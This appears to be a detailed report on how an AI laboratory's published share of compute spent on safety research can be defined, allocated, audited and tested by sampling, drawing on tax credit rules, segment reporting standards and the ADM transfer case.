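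Suppose the invented laboratory paid $2 an hour for 9,000,000 of its research hours under a long contract, and $4 an hour for the other 1,000,000, which it rented at short notice. Its research bill is $22 million. If the 600,000 safety hours all came from the long contract, they cost $1.2 million and the safety share is about 5.5%. If they all came from the short-notice rental, they cost $2.4 million and the share is about 10.9%. At the average price of $2.20 an hour, the share is 6%, the same as the safety share of hours.

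The average price is the sensible choice. The chips a safety job runs on may depend only on which were free, and a laboratory could otherwise raise its safety share by sending safety jobs to the most expensive chips. The laboratory could also avoid choosing a price by counting GPU-hours, but it would still have to convert fast and slow chips into a common unit.

Incremental cost is particularly misleading when measured in dollars. By 10 November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It has to make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times. When a developer has to pay for its chips anyway, another safety experiment adds almost nothing to the bill. But Anthropic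 also says that its customers want more compute than it has, and when chips are short, the experiment displaces other work, which a count of GPU-hours captures.

### One run and four safety shares

Suppose the invented laboratory's 600,000 claimed safety hours fall into two equal parts, instead of the five projects in the earlier example. The first 300,000 hours went to jobs that served only safety. The other 300,000 went to a single run of post-training, the stage after a model's main training in which developers shape how it behaves. The run taught the model to refuse dangerous requests and also to follow instructions and solve problems better. Everyone agrees that it served both safety and performance, and that performance was the main purpose.

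The laboratory could divide the run in four ways.

| Method | Hours of the run that count as safety | Total safety hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole run as safety | 300,000 | 600,000 | 6% |
| Attribute the run to its main purpose, performance | 0 | 300,000 | 3% |
| Count the incremental cost of safety | 60,000 | 360,000 | 3.6% |
| Apply a 40% key | 120,000 | 420,000 | 4.2% |

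The total is 10,000,000 hours under all four methods, because the whole run was research whichever purpose it served. The published 6% therefore depends on using the most generous method, which a reader could not tell from the percentage alone.

The incremental figure rests on an estimate that the run would have taken 240,000 hours if the laboratory had cared only about performance, so safety added the remaining 60,000. If a run for safety alone would have taken 150,000 hours, two separate runs would have taken 390,000, and combining them saved 90,000.

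Safety should be assigned at least the 60,000 hours that it added, since performance did not need them. It should be assigned at most 150,000, because the laboratory could have done the same safety training in a separate run of that size. The safety share should therefore fall between 3.6% and 4.5%, and of the three methods only the 40% key gives a figure in that range. Counting the whole run as safety assigns it twice what a separate safety run would have used, and attributing everything to performance leaves out the 60,000 hours that the laboratory used only to make the model safer.

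Within the range, the disagreement is over how to divide the 90,000 hours saved between safety and performance. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that works here. It calculates the hours each purpose adds in every possible order, then averages the results. If performance comes first, safety adds 60,000 hours. If safety comes first, it adds the full 150,000 hours of its own run. The average is 105,000 hours, which makes the safety share 4.05%, close to the result of the 40% key.

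The method is fair to both purposes, but it depends on two runs that never took place. A factory knows what it uses in an ordinary week, but a laboratory may never have trained the same model without the safety material. It could repeat a small version of the run with and without that material and scale up the difference, though small runs do not always predict large ones. If the models are similar enough, it could also use the amount of compute that post-training took before it added the safety material. An evaluator should ask how the laboratory arrived at the 240,000 hours, because lowering that figure to 200,000 would raise the incremental compute for safety from 60,000 hours to 100,000 without changing anything about the run.

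### Choosing a key

The 40% could come from several measures, which would give different shares. Suppose safety examples made up 40% of the tokens (small units of text, such as words or parts of words) that the model processed during the run. Safety examples are often short, since a refusal takes fewer words than a working program, so they might make up 55% of all examples. Five of the 20 people who worked on the run, or 25%, might belong to the safety team.

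| Key | Safety's part of the run | Hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40% | 120,000 | 4.2% |
| Examples | 55% | 165,000 | 4.65% |
| Staff | 25% | 75,000 | 3.75% |

Under the government's ranking, tokens would be the best of these keys. The chips spend their time processing text, so token counts come closest to measuring the resource consumed. The number of examples is a poor measure of compute if some are ten times as long as others. Headcount is only a stand-in, and a laboratory could change it by adding more of the safety team to the project. The range from the previous calculation also supports using tokens, because the examples key gives safety 165,000 hours, more than a separate safety run would have used.

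Token counts are also an imperfect allocation key. Post-training often requires the model to write several answers to the same question, and a question that takes eight attempts uses far more compute than one that takes two. A good key would count the text the model wrote as well as the text it read. Some individual examples also serve both purposes. A request for medical advice, for instance, can test both whether a model is careful and whether it knows medicine. The simplest rule for such examples is to treat them as performance unless a note written before the run gives a safety reason for including them.

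Errors in an allocation key matter less than the choice of method. If the evaluator decides that the right key was 30%, the safety share falls from 4.2% to 3.9%, whereas choosing between full counting and main purpose moves it by three percentage points. An evaluator with limited time should therefore first find the few large runs that serve both purposes and settle the method for those. For jobs too small to need their own statement of purpose, a laboratory could go by the main purpose instead of working out a key for each one.

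### Matching the method to the use

A laboratory that wants to show where all its compute went needs parts that add up to the whole. The incremental cost method leaves some hours unassigned. Safety added 60,000 hours to the 300,000-hour run, and performance would have added 150,000 to a run for safety alone, so 90,000 hours are assigned to neither. Counting the run in full for each purpose counts all 300,000 hours twice. Attribution to the main purpose does add up, but the result depends on one judgement. If performance accounts for 51% of a run in one quarter and 49% in the next, the whole run moves from performance to safety. An allocation key is therefore the best method for a general breakdown of compute, and also for the ordinary published safety share.

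A public target calls for more caution, because the laboratory has a reason to inflate the figure. If it can count a dual-purpose run in full, it can add a few safety examples to its largest product run and claim all the hours. If an allocation key divides the hours, the laboratory can claim only in proportion to the safety work it adds. Counting only incremental cost is stricter still, because the laboratory gains nothing by relabelling work it would have done anyway. This method suits a target meant to make developers do more for safety than they otherwise would, just as it suits a tax credit meant to bring about extra research.

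An incremental target is difficult to use because its baseline changes. Customers now expect a chatbot to refuse some requests, and a developer that sells to banks or hospitals might do much of its safety training for commercial reasons. As such training becomes normal commercial practice, its incremental cost falls towards zero, even if the laboratory trains its models as carefully as before. A regulator could fix the baseline for several years so that a laboratory does not lose credit for safety work just because its competitors have adopted it too.

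For a limit on capability compute, Dean and Larsen's strict rule would count all 300,000 hours of the run toward the limit and leave the laboratory with a safety share of 3%. That is a harsh measure of the laboratory's effort, but a softer rule would let the laboratory exempt capability training from the limit by mixing in some safety examples. Anthropic's rule for its own 6% resembles assigning compute to its main purpose, with ties not counted as safety.

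When comparing laboratories, it matters more that they use the same method than which method they use. Until a common standard exists, the best solution is to publish the figures behind the total. The invented laboratory could report that 3% of its research compute served only safety, that another 3% served both safety and performance, and that a key based on tokens assigns 1.2 percentage points of the second figure to safety. A reader who distrusts the key can use the 3% that served only safety, and one comparing the laboratory with a competitor that counts all dual-purpose compute as safety can use the combined 6%.

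Safety shares from different quarters are comparable only if the laboratory uses the same key. If it divided the run by tokens in one quarter and an identical run by examples in the next, its safety share would rise from 4.2% to 4.65%, or by about a tenth, with no additional safety work. The laboratory should record its key before each quarter begins, as a government contractor does. If it later finds a better one, it should publish both quarters under both keys, so that readers can see how much of any increase came from the new key.

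## Checking the total and the categories against outside evidence

A lab can label every job correctly, divide its shared runs by a sensible rule, and still publish the wrong safety share because some of its compute is missing from the total. This is why financial auditors usually test a total before its parts. If a company has left $3 million of bills out of its accounts, checking how it divided the recorded bills won't reveal the missing ones.

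### Four tests of a total

The auditor starts by reconciling the total to the general ledger, the company's master record of its transactions. If the company's list of computing costs adds up to $50 million and the ledger shows $53 million, the company has to explain the difference. But the company keeps both records, so they can agree and still be wrong.

Suppliers' records are better evidence than the company's own because the company doesn't produce them. The auditor asks suppliers what they sold to the company and what it still owes, and has them reply directly to the auditor so that nobody at the company can change the answer. An auditor looking for missing bills also writes to suppliers that the company appears to owe little or nothing, since an unrecorded bill makes the debt look smaller than it is.

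The auditor also tests the systems that produced the data, for example by following a few transactions from start to finish. Finally, the auditor estimates the total from independent information. Payroll, for instance, should be close to the number of employees multiplied by their average pay. It is best to make this estimate before looking at the recorded figure, because people easily find reasons to accept a number they have already seen.

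All four tests would work for compute. Suppose the invented laboratory rents 8,000 chips from cloud companies for a full 91-day quarter, and the companies confirm this to the examiner.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Chips rented, as confirmed by suppliers | 17,472,000 |
| Less repairs and faulty chips | 700,000 |
| Less hours when chips had no job | 1,372,000 |
| Hours the compute ledger should contain | 15,400,000 |
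| Hours it does contain | 15,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 400,000 |

If all the unexplained hours were research, the research total would be 10,400,000 hours and the safety share just under 5.8%. That still rounds to 6%, but the examiner should find out what those hours were used for, because somebody could easily keep work out of the ledger by running it on chips outside the usual scheduling software.

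The idle hours also need checking, because they come from the laboratory's own logs and no supplier can confirm them. The examiner could test those logs by running a job of known size, such as 64 chips for 10 hours, and checking whether 640 GPU-hours appear in the ledger. The examiner should repeat this test for every way staff can get chips.

### Which total to use

The denominator of the safety share is the total it is calculated against. The laboratory's 600,000 safety hours are 6% of its research compute and 4% of all its compute. If the laboratory left out 2,000,000 unlabeled research hours, the research denominator would fall to 8,000,000 hours and the share would rise to 7.5%.

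Leaving out the 2,000,000 unlabelled hours gives the same result as assuming that 7.5% of them, or 150,000 hours, were safety work. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them were, to 26%, if all of them were. If unclassified work counts as capability work, all of these hours belong in the denominator and none in the safety total.

The choice between research compute and all compute matters most when comparing laboratories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the spending of three developers. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and it calls them somewhat speculative. Its figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from their stock-market filings. The last column below converts an illustrative safety share of 6% of research compute into a share of all compute.

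| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research as a share of both | 6% of research as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 4.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 5.7% |

If safety were measured as a share of all compute, Z.ai would appear to care more about safety than Anthropic only because it had fewer customers to serve. Research compute is therefore the fairer denominator for comparing research priorities. However, outsiders can check all compute more easily, and a laboratory cannot shrink it by reclassifying research as product work. A laboratory could publish both percentages.

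Even "all compute" needs a definition, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run developers' models for their own customers, and a total could include or exclude that compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for this compute, whereas OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of how to count it could change its figures for the two companies' compute by around 10% to 25%. If a cloud company ran the invented laboratory's models for another 3,000,000 GPU-hours, counting those hours would lower the safety share of all compute from 4% to 3.3%.

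### Rules for a similar count

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the money and compute behind an AI model. They wrote them for laws that apply only above a certain size. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In short, the principles are:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system.
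2. Leave out the cost of existing resources that anyone can get for free.
3. Let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
5. Require itemised reports that somebody can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

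A developer near a legal threshold wants a low compute count, and a developer that publishes a safety share has a similar reason to want a small denominator. The first principle would help with both because it covers discarded versions of a model, data preparation, and any "teacher" model whose answers the developer used to train the final one. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training the more powerful model it learned from.

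The omitted work can be most of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating data, and unreleased models. If the invented laboratory counted only final runs in its denominator, and they took 9.6% of its research hours, its 600,000 safety hours would be 62.5% of that denominator.

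The third principle exempts safety work so that a legal threshold doesn't discourage it, but it has to change for a safety share, which needs that work in both the numerator and the denominator. If the laboratory left its 600,000 safety hours out of the 10,000,000 in the denominator, its share would rise from 6% to 6.4%. A developer subject to both a threshold and a safety target would gain twice from calling a job safety work, because the label would lower the compute counted toward the threshold and raise the published share. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable justification for each exemption, and an examiner could use the same document to check the safety share.

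Their reason for counting cost and compute separately also applies to the safety share. Data written by people can be expensive and use no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute. If a laboratory pays specialists to look for flaws in its models, safety could be a small share of its GPU-hours but a much larger share of its total research spending.

### GPU-hours, dollars and operations

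Counting GPU-hours gives an hour on an old chip the same weight as an hour on a new one. To avoid this, Epoch AI converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing their rated maximum speeds. It counts Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2.53 H100s. If the invented laboratory gave its safety researchers only H100s and ran half of its other research on GB200s, safety's share of research capacity would be 3.5%.

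One could also count operations, the calculations the chips performed. The count depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu warn that their figures measure spending, not operations, and that experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final training runs. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to debug their code, whereas developers take care to keep the hardware busy during a final run.

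| Unit | Assumption about the invented laboratory | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Every chip counts the same | 6% |
| Dollars | Every GPU-hour has the same average price | 6% |
| H100-equivalent hours | Half of the other research ran on GB200s, and the rest of the work on H100s | 3.5% |
| Operations | All chips are alike, with utilisation of 15% for safety jobs and 25% for other research | 3.7% |

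H100-equivalent hours are probably the best basis for a published share. They measure the capacity that the laboratory set aside for safety, and the laboratory could not inflate them by giving its safety team the oldest chips. Counting operations instead would lower the safety share whenever researchers stopped to fix a failed experiment, even though nobody else could use their chips during that time. Counting operations is better suited to a limit on capability research, where the concern is how much training a laboratory gets done.

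Operations are also harder to confirm. A supplier knows which chips it rented out and for how long, but not necessarily how efficiently each job used them. Denain and Wu had to assume a range for utilisation. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, they give 5% to 20% in their text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. A laboratory can measure utilisation for its own jobs, so an examiner would rely on the laboratory's measurements.

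### What invoices, chips and power can confirm

An examiner can compare the compute ledger with several kinds of evidence from outside the laboratory.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | The type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Whether the chips were busy |
| Purchase and delivery records | The chips that the laboratory owns | When they started work |
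| Electricity meters | Roughly how many chips were running | The exact mix of chips |

Each source has gaps that another can fill. Cloud invoices don't cover chips that the laboratory owns. Denain and Wu point out this gap in Z.ai's reported spending on research compute, which includes fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware Z.ai owns.

An examiner can use power readings to find chips missing from a laboratory's count. Based on Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. If the invented laboratory's 8,000 chips were all H100s, they would draw about 11.6 megawatts at full power. A meter reading of 16 megawatts for the computing equipment would mean at least 11,000 chips, and the examiner would ask about the other 3,000. But if the 16 megawatts covered the whole building, including cooling, and the building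 used 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment, that equipment would be using about 11.4 megawatts, which the 8,000 chips would account for.

Epoch AI has tried this kind of cross-check on companies, using only public information. It estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, though their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

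The two measures agree less well for Anthropic. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, and OpenAI may not be a reliable source on a competitor. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100s, with a 90% range from 842,000 to 1.72 million.

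An outsider relying on an estimate that uncertain would rarely catch an error in a safety share. The same relative range around the invented laboratory's 15,000,000 GPU-hours would run from about 10.6 million to 21.7 million, so the outsider could easily miss 2,000,000 omitted research hours. An examiner who had the suppliers' confirmations would see the gap immediately.

The total is harder to check when a laboratory belongs to a larger company. Google DeepMind shares its parent company's chips with search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part of Google's working AI chips at between 32% and 67%, and says the estimate involves significant guesswork. Google's suppliers could confirm how many chips they delivered, but only Google's internal records would show how many chip-hours DeepMind received. A DeepMind safety share would therefore depend on how Google divides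 compute internally, as well as on how jobs are classified.

None of this evidence shows what a job was for. A cloud company charges the same for a chip that tests a safeguard as for one that trains a product, and the chip uses about the same power either way. An examiner can confirm the 15,000,000 hours from outside evidence but has to rely on the laboratory's records to tell which 600,000 were safety work.

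### Categories that follow management's own reports

Listed companies face a similar problem when they report results for separate parts of the business, called segments. Under ASC 280, the US rule on segments, a company reports by the divisions its managers use to allocate resources and judge performance. Deloitte's *Management Approach to Segment Reporting* lists two advantages: investors can better predict what managers will do, and the figures cost little to produce because the company already has them.

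Many investors wanted more detail about each segment's costs. FASB's *Segment Reporting (Topic 280)* (2023), an amendment by the board that writes US accounting rules, requires companies to disclose a segment's significant expenses if the person or group that allocates resources regularly receives them. The rule also covers amounts that are easy to calculate from what that person or group receives, so a company can't avoid disclosure by reporting percentages internally. The company has to report the segment's remaining costs and gains as other items and describe them.

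If the invented laboratory followed this rule, and its chief executive regularly received a report showing 10,000,000 research hours and a 6% safety share, the laboratory would have to publish the 600,000 safety hours. This would make it harder to use a strict definition of safety work for its own decisions and a generous one for the public. But the laboratory would have nothing to disclose if its chief executive never received a safety figure, so a laboratory embarrassed by the figure could stop preparing it.

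ASC 280 requires segment revenues, profits and assets to reconcile with the company's totals, but it exempts the new expense lines, as BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* notes. A company could report $30 million of research in one segment and $50 million in another, show $100 million in its income statement, and not explain the other $20 million. A report on compute should not copy this exemption, because every unexplained hour of research compute affects the denominator of the safety share.

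Following management's categories makes a company's figures consistent with its internal reports but does little to make them comparable with other companies' figures. US companies reported by industry until the rule changed in 1998. Segment profits then became less comparable, according to Hinson, Tucker and Weng (2019). *The Impact of SFAS No. 131* records critics' complaint that the new standard did not define segment profit, so two companies could leave different costs out of it. Similarly, one laboratory might classify monitoring internally as safety work and another as an operating cost, so their published safety shares could differ greatly even if both followed their internal reports faithfully.

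ASC 280 partly makes up for this by requiring every company to report revenue by product and by country, however it organises itself. Laboratories could similarly publish their own categories alongside a short list shared by all laboratories, such as work that served only safety, dual-purpose work, monitoring, other research, and serving customers.

### False categories inside a correct total

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a large US food-processing company, had three segments that regularly sold to one another. It told investors that it recorded these sales at close to market prices. Nutrition was the smallest segment, but ADM presented it as an important source of growth. From 2020 to 2022, ADM repeatedly forecast that Nutrition's operating profit would rise by 15% to 20% a year.

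The SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026) describes how, when the Nutrition segment was about to miss its targets, executives had other segments give it rebates or better prices, sometimes on sales that had already taken place. The transfers came to $4.7 million in 2019, $20.7 million in 2021 and $9.1 million in 2022. Without them, Nutrition's profit would have grown by 17% in 2021 instead of the reported 20%, and by 5% in 2022 instead of 7%.

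Every dollar that Nutrition gained came from another segment, so after settling the case, ADM could point out that the transactions had not affected its consolidated earnings, balance sheet or cash flows. As with other classification shifting, neither reconciling the total nor asking outside suppliers would have revealed the problem. The category still mattered to investors. In January 2024, ADM announced an internal investigation, withdrew its forecast for Nutrition and put its chief financial officer on leave, and its shares fell by 24% on the next trading day.

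ADM agreed in January 2026 to pay a $40 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and two former executives also settled. The SEC (2026) separately sued ADM's former chief financial officer, Vikram Luthar, alleging that he directed improper transfers.

People in ADM's other segments had a reason to help Nutrition, because some of their bonuses depended on its growth. By 2022 they were becoming less willing, and one executive told Nutrition's president that "the charitable bank is closed". A laboratory that paid all its managers a bonus for reaching a safety target would likewise give its capability teams a reason to hand over compute hours.

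Suppose the invented laboratory has a central team that generates data for every research group and charges each group for the GPU-hours. After the quarter ends, the laboratory reassigns 100,000 of those hours from capability groups to the safety group. The safety share rises to 7%, as with any relabelling of that size, but the suppliers' confirmations and electricity readings stay the same.

To find such a transfer, the examiner should check hours that moved between groups as well as late edits to job labels. ADM's transfers had several warning signs: the original sales agreements did not provide for them, staff were looking for adjustments of a particular size, and the company had no evidence that an outside customer would have received the same terms. A lab has no market price for comparison, but the examiner can ask whether the central team would have charged a capability group the same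 number of hours for the same data.

### Restating earlier periods

The research credit has a consistency rule to stop companies from reporting false growth by changing their definitions. If a company starts counting a type of cost as research, it must also count that type in the base years it measures growth against. The rule applies even if the company can no longer amend its tax returns for those years.

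As a simplified example, a tax credit pays 10% of any growth in research spending. A company spends $10 million on research and $2 million on testing in each of two years, but counts the testing as research only in the second year. Its research spending seems to have grown by $2 million, which earns a credit of $200,000. If it restates the first year to include testing, as the rule requires, both years come to $12 million and the credit is zero.

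FASB has a similar but weaker rule for segments. If a company starts giving its managers a significant research figure for each segment, it must add the same line to the earlier periods in its report. It can leave the earlier periods unchanged if the information does not exist and would cost too much to produce, but then it normally has to show the current year on both the old and new bases. If it changes only how it measures a segment's profit, such as how it divides shared costs, it need not restate earlier periods, but it must disclose the change and any effect on profit.

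The stricter tax rule is the better model for a safety share. Suppose the invented laboratory reports 6% in one quarter. In the next, it widens its definition to include work on making models more reliable and reports 8%, with the research total unchanged. If 180,000 hours in the first quarter also fit the wider definition, the restated share for that quarter is 7.8%. The reported shares differ by 2 percentage points, but under the wider definition the increase is only 0.2 points.

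Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing counting standards as often as every quarter because the technology changes quickly. Frequent changes to the standards would make restating earlier figures more important and more work. A laboratory that kept the code, data and stated purpose of each job could reclassify old jobs under the new definition. If it had kept only the old labels, it could at least publish the current quarter under both definitions.

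### Counting published research

An outsider without access to these records could classify a laboratory's publications by subject and use the safety share as a rough check. This takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only what the laboratory chooses to publish. Developers have a commercial reason to keep capability research secret and less reason to hide most safety research. If the invented laboratory finished 20 safety projects and 180 others, and published 15 of each, half of its publications would be about safety even though the safety projects used only 6% of its research compute.

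The result also depends on which publications are counted. A company's main blog features the work it wants to promote, a full index of papers includes minor results, and a safety team may publish on its own site. A developer that also studies biology or the weather will have a lower proportion of safety papers, however much it works on making its chatbots safe. Counting papers also gives one that took 50 GPU-hours the same weight as one that took 500,000.

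The proportion is therefore too unreliable to confirm or refute a claim of 6%. An auditor might use it to question an extreme claim, such as a safety share of 30% from a laboratory that had published no safety research for a year. Even then, the laboratory could have a good explanation, since monitoring and confidential tests may use a lot of compute without producing a paper.

Individual papers are more useful to an examiner. If a safety paper reports that researchers trained 40 small models, the examiner can estimate the compute this took, say 30,000 GPU-hours, and look for the jobs in the ledger. If the jobs appear under capability research, the lab has claimed too little safety compute. If the ledger contains only 3,000 hours for the project, either the estimate is wrong or the researchers used chips that the ledger does not cover.

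## Testing a sample and projecting the result

An examiner might take an hour to trace one job to its code, data and stated purpose. If the invented laboratory ran 20,000 research jobs in the quarter, checking them all would take one person about ten years. Tax examiners and financial auditors have the same problem, so they check a sample of items and use the results to estimate the rest.

The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2011-42* (2011) sets out how a company may support its tax return with a statistical sample. It generally rules out sampling where more accurate evidence is readily available. The lab should therefore add up its GPU-hours from the whole compute ledger and sample only to find out what the hours were for.

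### Planning the draw

The IRS requires a written plan before anyone draws the sample. The plan defines the total and reconciles it to the tax return. It also describes the list the sample comes from (the sampling frame), the unit to draw, the number of units, and how the company will evaluate each one.

The laboratory's compute ledger is the sampling frame, so a job missing from it cannot be selected. The laboratory should lock the ledger before the draw so that nobody can relabel a job once they know an examiner will look at it. The evaluator could then choose the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates the random numbers. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Statistical Sampling Procedures Document* (2023), written for the commission's audits for US states, notes that the seed lets someone else recreate the draw.

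When jobs differ in size, the choice of sampling unit affects which ones the examiner is likely to test. If the examiner draws jobs, a four-minute test is as likely to be selected as a run of 50,000 GPU-hours. If the examiner draws individual GPU-hours and traces each to its job, larger jobs are more likely to be selected. In a draw of 100 GPU-hours from 300,000, a job of 12,800 GPU-hours has about a 99% chance of selection, and a job of 100 GPU-hours has about a 3% chance.

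Auditors examine very large items individually and sample the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US listed companies, gives the example of an item that could by itself contain more error than the auditor is willing to tolerate. The laboratory's 300,000-hour dual-purpose run is clearly large enough to examine individually. It makes up half of the claimed 600,000 hours, so about half of any random sample of hours would otherwise come from that run.

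The examiner can also divide the remaining hours into groups, called strata, and sample each separately. Suppose people launched 200,000 of those hours and AI agents launched 100,000, and the records support 96% of the people's hours as safety work but only 54% of the agents' hours. Suppose also that results vary more among the agents' hours, with a standard deviation of 0.35 compared with 0.12 for the people's. Drawing 50 hours from each group then gives an estimate as precise as drawing about 225 from the whole pool.

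The sample size needed depends mainly on how much the results vary and how precise the answer has to be. The Multistate Tax Commission advises quadrupling the sample to halve the margin of error, for example from 400 items to 1,600. Population size hardly matters once the population is much larger than the sample, so a laboratory with ten times as much compute would not need ten times as many checks.

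### The calculation for the claimed hours

The examiner first reviews the dual-purpose run separately and uses the token key to allow 120,000 of its 300,000 hours. The laboratory says the other 300,000 claimed hours served only safety. The examiner draws 100 of these hours at random, finds the job each hour belongs to, and decides what fraction of that job the records support as safety work.

Suppose the records fully support 70 of the 100 hours, half-support 24 and do not support the remaining six. The mean supported fraction is 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error, which measures how much the mean would vary from one random sample to another, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size:

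0.30 ÷ √100 = 0.03

To get the one-sided 95% lower limit, the examiner subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the mean:

0.82 − 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.77

A limit calculated this way falls at or below the true fraction in about 95% of samples. The IRS accepts the multiplier 1.645 if the sample has at least 100 units in every stratum that the company did not examine in full. For smaller samples, the company must use a slightly larger multiplier.

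| Estimate | Supported fraction | Hours supported | Hours allowed from the run | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (the point estimate) | 0.82 | 246,000 | 120,000 | 3.7% |
| 95% lower limit | 0.77 | 231,000 | 120,000 | 3.5% |

The laboratory published 6%. Most of the fall comes from the run, where the examiner disallowed 180,000 hours without any sampling.

### When the IRS accepts the point estimate

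Relative precision is the margin of error divided by the estimate. If it is 10% or less, a company may use the point estimate. If it is 15% or more, the company must use whichever 95% limit gives it the smaller benefit, which for a credit is the lower one. Between 10% and 15%, the IRS uses a sliding formula:

Estimate = point estimate − [(relative precision − 0.10) ÷ 0.05] × (point estimate − less favourable limit)

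The IRS applies the test to the adjustment, meaning the difference between what the company reported and what the sample supports. The laboratory's adjustment is 0.18, and its margin of error is about 0.049, or about 27% of the adjustment. Under the IRS rule, the laboratory would therefore have to use the lower limit and report 3.5%. If the test used 0.82 instead of the adjustment, the margin of error would be 6%, which would seem to pass easily.

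A larger sample would help, assuming it had the same mean and standard deviation.

| Hours drawn | Relative precision of the adjustment | Fraction the laboratory could claim | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 0.77 | 3.5% |
| 500 | 12% | 0.81 | 3.6% |
| 752 | 10% | 0.82 | 3.7% |

Checking another 652 hours would therefore raise the share by about 0.15 percentage points. The examiner could probably use the time better on the dual-purpose run, where a ten-point change in the key moves the share by twice as much.

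When the test is applied to the adjustment, a claim that is almost entirely correct will often fail, because its adjustment is small and a small number is hard to estimate to within 10% of itself. Failing reduces the claim only slightly, because its lower limit is usually close to its point estimate.

A serious mistake in the sampling method costs a company far more than poor precision does, because the IRS then refuses any projection and considers only the items the company examined. If the laboratory had let its staff choose which hours to check, it could lose credit for every job outside the sample, even if good records supported the jobs inside it.

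### Who bears the uncertainty

When the IRS does the sampling, the uncertainty works in the company's favour. Under the IRS examiner's manual (2002), examiners generally set the proposed adjustment so that 95% of the time it is no greater than a full examination would have produced. The uncertainty counts against whichever side relies on the sample.

An evaluator who followed the manual would reduce the laboratory's claim only by the error that the sample shows with 95% confidence. The supported fraction would then be the upper limit of 0.87, and the safety share would be 3.8%. If the laboratory instead used the same 100 hours to prove its claim, they would support a share of 3.5%.

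For a published share, the lower limit is the better choice because the laboratory controls the records and can usually do more than the evaluator to reduce the uncertainty. The laboratory could also publish the point estimate beside the limit, since a reader comparing laboratories would want the most likely value as well as the cautious one.

### How an auditor decides whether an error is acceptable

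A financial auditor usually tests whether the company's own figure is close enough. Before sampling, the auditor sets a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with other errors. The auditor then projects the errors in the sample to the whole account and compares the result with that limit.

In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample covers one-twentieth of the items, so the projected overstatement is $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from the items examined individually. If the total is well below the tolerable misstatement, such as $10,000 against $50,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident in the account. If the total is only slightly below the tolerable misstatement, the true error may well exceed it.

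For the laboratory's "about 6%", the tolerable misstatement would be the 50,000 GPU-hours that rounding allows. The projected error in the sampled hours is 54,000 GPU-hours and the run adds another 180,000, so the auditor would reject the figure.

If the laboratory had applied the key itself, it would have claimed 420,000 hours and could have published "about 4%". That figure allows for an error of 70,000 hours, because the remaining 350,000 hours would be 3.5%, which still rounds to 4%. The projected error would be 54,000 hours, or about 69,000 at the 95% limit, which is only just within the allowance. If the laboratory had published "4.2%" instead, the allowance would have been only 5,000 hours.

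The PCAOB leaves more to judgement than the IRS does. Auditors may use nonstatistical samples, though a properly planned one will ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical sample. They can test fewer items if the company's controls are strong or if other tests address the same risk. A lab that required staff to state each job's purpose before launch and recorded every later change to it could reasonably expect a smaller sample than one that labelled its jobs at the end of the quarter.

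Sometimes auditors cannot check an item, for example because a document is missing. They first ask whether counting such items as errors would change the conclusion. If it would, they look for other evidence and consider what the missing documents suggest about the company's honesty.

The evaluator's next step also depends on what caused the errors. If the six unsupported hours came from six teams that misread the instructions, the projection may be enough. If they all came from one manager who relabelled jobs in the last week, the evaluator should examine everything else that manager changed.

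### Choosing the largest projects

In a judgement sample, the examiner or the company picks the items instead of drawing them at random. The largest projects are a natural choice because a few of them can cover much of the spending. In *Union Carbide Corp., et al. v. Comm* (2009), the company and the IRS agreed to take five of the largest of 106 projects to trial, and the U.S. Tax Court found that two of them were qualified research.

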